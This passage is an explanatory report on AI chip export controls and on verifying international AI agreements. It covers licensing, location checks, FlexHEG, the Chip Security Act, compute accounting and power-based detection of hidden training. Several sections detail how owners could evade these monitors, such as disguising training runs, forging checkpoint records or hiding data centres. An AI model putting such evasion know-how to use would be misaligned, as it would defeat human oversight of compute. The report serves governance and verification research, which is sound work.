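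An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 10^21 operations in a month. If each licence allowed that much, a training run of 10^26 operations would need 100,000 licences, and the regulator would notice a request for that many. The regulator would learn how much computing the owner plans to do, but nothing about the data or the model.

Offline licensing mainly addresses smuggling and broken promises. A smuggled chip would become useless once its licence expired, unless the smuggler could keep getting new licences under a false name. Licensing would also help with lawful sales, because BIS could refuse to renew the licence for an H200 whose Chinese buyer had passed it to the military. CNAS adds that regular renewal would let the manufacturer require security updates.

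The second mechanism, the fixed set, limits how chips work together. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a group, and chips exchange data at full speed within their group but only slowly with chips outside it. This addresses a different problem, that a buyer could lawfully obtain many chips, perhaps in small orders, and join them into a cluster for training frontier models. A set of 256 H100s, for example, would need about 12 years to train Llama 3.1 405B at 40 per cent utilisation.

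A fixed set does much less to limit inference. Even eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit numbers. A fixed set may also become a weaker barrier to training as distributed training improves, so the limit on outside communication would have to fall over time. CNAS describes a similar mechanism, "bandwidth bottlenecking", with limits that the exporter could update after the sale. An adjustable limit could keep up with new training methods, but the owner could try to attack the update mechanism.

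### Designs that go further

Some versions need no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simple form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chip would need three fairly common security features. It must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, or the owner could install a version without the licence check. It must block a return to older firmware, which also lacks the check. And it needs protected memory that keeps its contents without power, so that the owner can't reuse an old licence by restarting the chip.

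Other designs would report on a chip's work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes measurements, such as the size of a workload or the number of hours a chip has run, that outsiders could trust without seeing the data. These records might also help countries check compliance with an international agreement. CNAS suggests using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove which program is running there and keep its data secret.

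FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", is the most ambitious design. It places a separate security processor next to the AI chip and protects both against tampering. The security processor checks each job against a set of rules and blocks any job that breaks them. The rules could, for example, cap the size of a training run or require a licence. FlexHEG is meant to make the check impossible to bypass without destroying the device, even for someone with the skill and equipment to take it apart. It is also meant to let the rules change without building new chips, since nobody knows today which computations will be dangerous in five years.

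*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG licences that expire after a set time, acting as a remote off switch. According to the paper, ordinary licensing and registration of compute are possible now, but licences enforced by hardware still need research and development. Location checks have moved much faster. Two years after IAPS recommended them, Nvidia had software that estimates where its chips are, and researchers had tested the principle on H100s.

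### Security holes, distrust and abuse

The most common objection is that any such mechanism is a backdoor, a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a device. Critics usually cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s as a way to protect communications. It let officials read private data and had serious security flaws. CNAS replies that Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, also enforces rules in hardware but protects its users' privacy. It argues that a good mechanism needs neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor.

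This reply is convincing for location checks. The chip only has to sign a random number, so the check reveals the chip's distance from the landmark and nothing about the owner's data. The Decoder reports that software experts also think location checks are possible without compromising security. The reply is much weaker for offline licensing. If licences come from one office, a hacker who disables that office can stop many chips once their licences run out. A hacker who steals the signing key can issue free licences to smugglers. Longer licences reduce the danger from a disabled office, but they also let smuggled chips run longer.

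Offline licensing also gives a government a new kind of power. The United States could refuse to renew licences for chips in an allied country during a trade dispute, harming the companies and hospitals that depend on them. Clear legal limits, or requiring several countries to agree before licences lapse, would reduce this danger. But buyers would have to trust these safeguards to last, which is difficult because American export policy has changed often.

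Industry groups worry that foreign buyers will avoid tracked chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also asks whether such measures would preserve trust in American technology. For now, buyers have few alternatives because China is itself short of AI chips. Some customers might prefer a chip with a location check to no chip, if the check led BIS to approve the sale.

Engineers also disagree about how long this would take. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, and the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Transformer quotes an IAPS estimate that location checks could take as little as six months, because Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary keys. Both can be right, because updating firmware is much faster than designing a chip that resists physical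 attack. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

How much this matters depends on the attack. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If an attack takes a specialist a day per chip, unlocking enough H100s for a frontier training run would take decades of specialist labor. But a software flaw that can be exploited on every chip would defeat the whole system at once.

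Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's local customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to add checks on customers, but not to drop location checks, because a chip that should be in Singapore and turns up in Shenzhen is evidence of a crime whoever is using it.

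### Nvidia's software and China's suspicion

Nvidia long resisted mandatory tracking. In 2025, China's cybersecurity agency asked whether Nvidia's products gave the United States access, and the company said its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. Chinese officials had reason to ask, since Congress was considering a tracking bill. Tracking poses the same commercial problem for Nvidia as backdoors, because either could make foreign customers stop trusting its products.

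In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data-centre operators monitor the health and use of their chips. It stressed that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology", but that does not rule out estimating a chip's location in software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay and server data to check whether chips are where they should be.

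Nvidia may have been more positive about the technology in private than the industry was in public. Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsors the tracking bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation. The evidence is therefore one supporter's account, though Nvidia's next step fits it well.

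On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company also plans to apply the new American remote-access rules to its servers worldwide and is setting up a national security team. A new head of compliance will report to both Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

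This is a real change, but it leaves large gaps. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, while Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s, H200s and related chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement. It applies to neoclouds and not to every foreign buyer, so a smuggler's shell company could avoid it by claiming to be some other kind of business. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, which is the conflict of interest CSET warns about.

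### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and others introduced a version in the House. The act would require location checks or similar measures for exported AI chips. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026.

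That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so nobody has to invent new hardware. The department can choose among several types, including timed replies, on-site audits and written statements from companies. The bill's effect depends heavily on that choice, because timed replies could reveal a diverted chip within days, while a smuggler could lie in a written statement.

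In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips or set up dummy servers in time, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's response.

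Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last congressional leader whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). At a Senate hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had denied in 2025. The Act isn't law yet, because Congress hasn't passed the defence bill and the president hasn't signed it.

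The Chip Security Act would help the government find chips but not disable them. Foster wants to go further, and Reuters reported on his earlier plan for rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect to others.

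## Checking how large data centres are used

If the United States and China agreed to test all very large AI models for dangerous abilities before using them widely, each government would want proof that the other was keeping the agreement, but neither would let a rival copy its models or read its code. Location checks could show where the chips are, but not what they are computing. Dario Amodei's plan for pacing AI, which ends in agreements with authoritarian governments, would depend on solving this problem.

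*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how inspectors could check compliance with such an agreement. This RAND working paper is based on published research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months.

### Four things to establish

Companies that own or use large clusters would first declare, confidentially, which chips they have and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

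1. The declarations are accurate. If a developer says that certain code and data produced a model, they really did.
2. The declared work follows the rules. If the agreement requires a safety test, for example, the model passed it, and the developer didn't submit a different model.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that they didn't declare.

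If all four are true, nobody can have broken the agreement on a large scale. But a government that wants to cheat needs only one gap. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, that government will build a hidden data centre, and the other checks will make little difference.

The second point also depends on good tests. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 overview of its earlier report on verification, warns that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors could confirm that a model passed every agreed test and still know little about how dangerous it is.

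### Six ways of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle establish all four things by itself, so the others would still provide some assurance if one failed.

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the closest view. A chip with secure boot, which loads only approved system software, could keep a signed record of the code and data behind each result. Confidential Computing, which runs programs in a chip's protected areas, would let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. The main problem is that researchers keep finding ways to break such features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon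 after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Each side might also have to trust chips that its rival designed.

A network tap is a separate device that records a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. It takes a sample because the data moves so fast that recording all of it would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less. Analysts would check whether the recordings fit the declared work, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to work out from them which program a cluster ran. Taps between servers look feasible because that equipment follows fairly open standards. Tapping the connections between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced and closely guarded parts of a server. The closely related FlexHEG design, which uses a separate security processor, also faces the difficulty of identifying the program.

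Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power draw and heat. Standard electricity meters may already be good enough for a whole data centre, but measuring individual chips precisely could require millions of new devices. Sensors don't show which code or data the chips are using, so inspectors would also use a small "trusted cluster" to re-run parts of the declared work. The inspectors would supply and operate the cluster's chips, while the developer would control what information leaves the building. Someone still has to build such a cluster and work out how much computing a given power reading represents.

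The other three layers rely on people, because large AI projects involve too many to keep a secret easily. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A whistleblower programme could offer informants money, anonymity or asylum. Baker and colleagues suggest that many employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that the employer can't tell who made a report. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such a programme could start quickly, but nobody knows how many people would come forward against a determined government.

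Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to do this. Interviews need no new technology, but people can lie, and polygraphs are unreliable. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists research on better lie detection as an option. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this research because governments could abuse better lie detection.

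National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, and the major powers have decades of practice. But their evidence is hard for other countries to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that spying can reveal the broad shape of a rival's AI investments but can't reliably show what all its data centres are computing.

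All three methods become less effective if a government uses a small, loyal group or if AI systems do most of the research. People would still have to build and maintain the data centres, and some of them could notice an undeclared site, but fewer people would know which models the chips were training.

### Re-running samples of a training run

To confirm that a model came from the declared code and data, inspectors could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much compute as the original. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they re-run random samples instead. The method uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters that developers save during training. Baker and colleagues describe roughly this procedure:

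1. The developer makes its code, data and checkpoints available inside the trusted cluster.
2. The inspectors choose several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. For each pair, they start from the earlier checkpoint and run the declared code on the declared data.
4. They compare the result with the later checkpoint.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and 50 of them don't match the declaration. If the inspectors re-run 60 intervals, the chance of choosing at least one of the 50 is

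1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

The re-runs take only 6 per cent of the original compute. For a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the inspectors would need about 500 H100s for 90 days.

Inspectors who rerun a computation may not get exactly the same result, even if the developer reported it honestly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers, which can vary from run to run. Developers can make inference exactly repeatable, for example by using whole numbers. For training, inspectors may have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

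Re-running samples isn't enough, because someone could also try to forge a convincing record. One of the best safeguards is to make the developer process its training data in a random order it didn't choose. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces new training material as it learns. Baker and colleagues treat that as a special case for which other checks might work, but it has become a serious gap now that developers rely so heavily on reinforcement learning.

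Inspectors can check inference in the same way, by rerunning a sample of past prompts through the model. But the company would have to keep its users' prompts, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data.

### Accounting for the compute

Re-running samples can confirm the work that a developer declares, but it can't reveal work that the developer left out. For that, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares what a data centre could have computed with what its owner declared. Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s that runs for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

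10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the re-run samples support the declared 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of work, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP remains unexplained. That is as much as nearly 1,900 of the chips could do in the 90 days, or about a sixth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The owner may have trained a secret model, or there may be an innocent explanation. If interruptions kept this cluster idle for a tenth of the time, slightly more than Meta's, that alone would explain half of the difference. The rest could come from a small error in the utilisation estimate:

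| Assumed utilisation | What the cluster could have done (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0 |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 × 10^24 |

The unexplained amount of compute is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can make it disappear or double. Assuming utilisation of 32.5 per cent clears the owner, while assuming 50 per cent leaves more compute unexplained than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The error also grows with the size of the cluster. For 200,000 H100s, one percentage point of utilisation over 90 days amounts to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

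Utilisation is hard to estimate from outside. It can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Power draw is only a rough guide, since it also depends on temperature and number format. Developers often recalculate intermediate results during training because that can be faster than fetching them from memory, so the chips do more operations than the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives.

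Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. Inspectors could assume the developer used its chips efficiently, then compare the chip-hours the declared work should have taken with the chip-hours actually used. They could estimate the number of operations from power readings. Or they could check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared work.

With the first method, inspectors would assume high utilisation, so a very efficient developer couldn't hide its spare capacity. But an honest developer with mediocre software would then appear to have used compute it hadn't declared. Baker and colleagues propose helping such developers reach the expected efficiency, perhaps in return for payment. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which is awkward if the inspectors come from a rival country. They conclude that measuring chips from outside works best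 for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute.

### Recognising training by its power draw

An agreement might restrict training but allow inference. Inspectors could then start with the simpler task of checking whether a data centre is training anything at all. During training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and communication with each other, and regular parameter updates also affect power use. Four studies in 2026 tested whether outsiders can recognise these patterns.

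In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings from the chip itself, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Both teams trained software to distinguish AI training from other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe, but recorded the permitted work first and then flagged anything that looked different. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter for a whole data centre.

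| Study | Hardware | Sample | Main result | Training disguised as permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 normal and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of training flagged | The same for five disguises |
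| Kimpson and colleagues | None (simulation) | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% detected | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

The software was worst at detecting disguises that were new to it. Even so, the detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's software was at least 90 per cent for 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise they tried. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate for their hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent by adding a check for the brief dip in power when the parameters change.

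Disguising training also slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a developer using the most effective disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model. Power monitoring could therefore slow even violations that it fails to detect.

Inspectors would need to trust the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari's readings pass through software that the data centre's owner may control, so the chips would need protection against false readings. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but Kimpson's method also needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording could make the monitor raise alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, and a corrupt one could make it miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

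Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run involves many chips at once. But none of these studies measured a large cluster. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and the whole-building results come from simulated data. The simulated meter detects a regular rhythm, which other kinds of computing can also produce.

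Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification useful but too coarse to verify most agreements, because it can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Reinforcement learning, which Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test, may also be harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does in inference.

### What is possible with existing hardware

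MIRI thinks inspectors could visit data centres, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. Harack and colleagues think governments could already verify an agreement to pool chips or money for a shared project. They conclude that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack and colleagues are much more pessimistic about checking AI in weapons and other mobile military devices.

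The groups disagree about how far to trust today's chips. Harack and colleagues think checks could start quickly using Confidential Computing because some leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and MIRI doubts that they could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. The history of broken security features supports the more cautious view.

Harack and colleagues also describe an alternative that doesn't rely on the AI chips. New devices in the network would produce a cryptographic commitment for all data that passes through. This is a short code that fixes what the data was without revealing it. The developer would later supply the data to a neutral data centre, which would check it against the code and test whether the work followed the rules. They think engineers might design and build such devices in as little as several months, but they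 leave open how long installing them everywhere would take and what it would cost.

The three groups agree that verification is achievable with enough work, but they didn't reach that view independently. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) reviews eight proposals, including those from RAND, Oxford and MIRI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about checking data centres that inspectors can enter. If inspectors can't establish how the chips are being used, they can have the power cut, and it is much easier to verify that a building is switched off.

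Finding hidden sites is the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. This limit comes from a single study, whose software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed the few smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. When someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Spreading training over many small sites makes detection even harder.

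The terms of the agreement determine whether a hidden site of 10,000 H100s matters. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a certain amount of compute: MIRI's draft treaty, a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

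| Proposal | Training banned above | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 325 |
| The "pause button" | 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but it would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Satellite images could therefore provide much of the monitoring needed for the two higher limits. MIRI's limit would require governments to know where almost every AI chip is, and MIRI's draft would start monitoring at just 16 H100s. Even in a declared data centre, this limit would be hard to check through compute accounting, because 10^24 FLOP is worth only 1.3 percentage points of utilisation in the example with 10,000 H100s.

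Tracking chips from the factory would help with new ones, but many are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most about a million chips, but most of those probably belong to small, ordinary owners.

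### Secrets, power and the right to inspect

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of those who run it. An inspector's device could also be a tool for spying or sabotage. They propose several guardrails:

- Check only very large uses of compute, and leave smaller users alone.
- Analyse sensitive data inside secure systems that release very little information, such as whether the developer complied.
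- Use simple, open designs for the monitoring devices, and let the owners of data centres take some apart at random.
- Require several parties to approve any action that would disable chips.

The first guardrail leaves out dangerous models that need little compute, as does the similar exemption that Sastry and colleagues propose. The last guardrail could let a government that broke the agreement block its own punishment, depending on whose approval is required.

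Sceptics doubt that states would ever allow such inspections. A great power has good reason to keep foreigners away from its best models, particularly if its army and intelligence services use the same data centres. Harack and colleagues call this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. They advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspections would reveal less. Koopmanschap and Barten studied only technical feasibility and acknowledge that concerns about sovereignty may stop an agreement before any technical limit does.

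Rivals have sometimes accepted extensive inspection under nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Scher notes that treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and other intelligence tools, and banned interference with them. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles also helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. Hosts protected their secrets by accompanying inspectors everywhere, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors still read their instruments on site under the owner's supervision.

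An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but to verify rules on AI, inspectors have to establish what code and data a computer used, which is very close to the secret the owner wants to keep. The trusted cluster is supposed to solve this problem, but both sides would have to believe it was secure before putting their most valuable models into it.

A right to inspect may also be less useful than it seems. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, and the host can't refuse. Scher reports that no country has ever used this right.

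Baker and colleagues think a crisis could change what governments are willing to accept, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons. The technology would have to be ready by then. Funders gave $4.1 million to FlexHEG research in 2024 and announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025, which is very little for systems that would have to withstand attacks by the world's best intelligence agencies.
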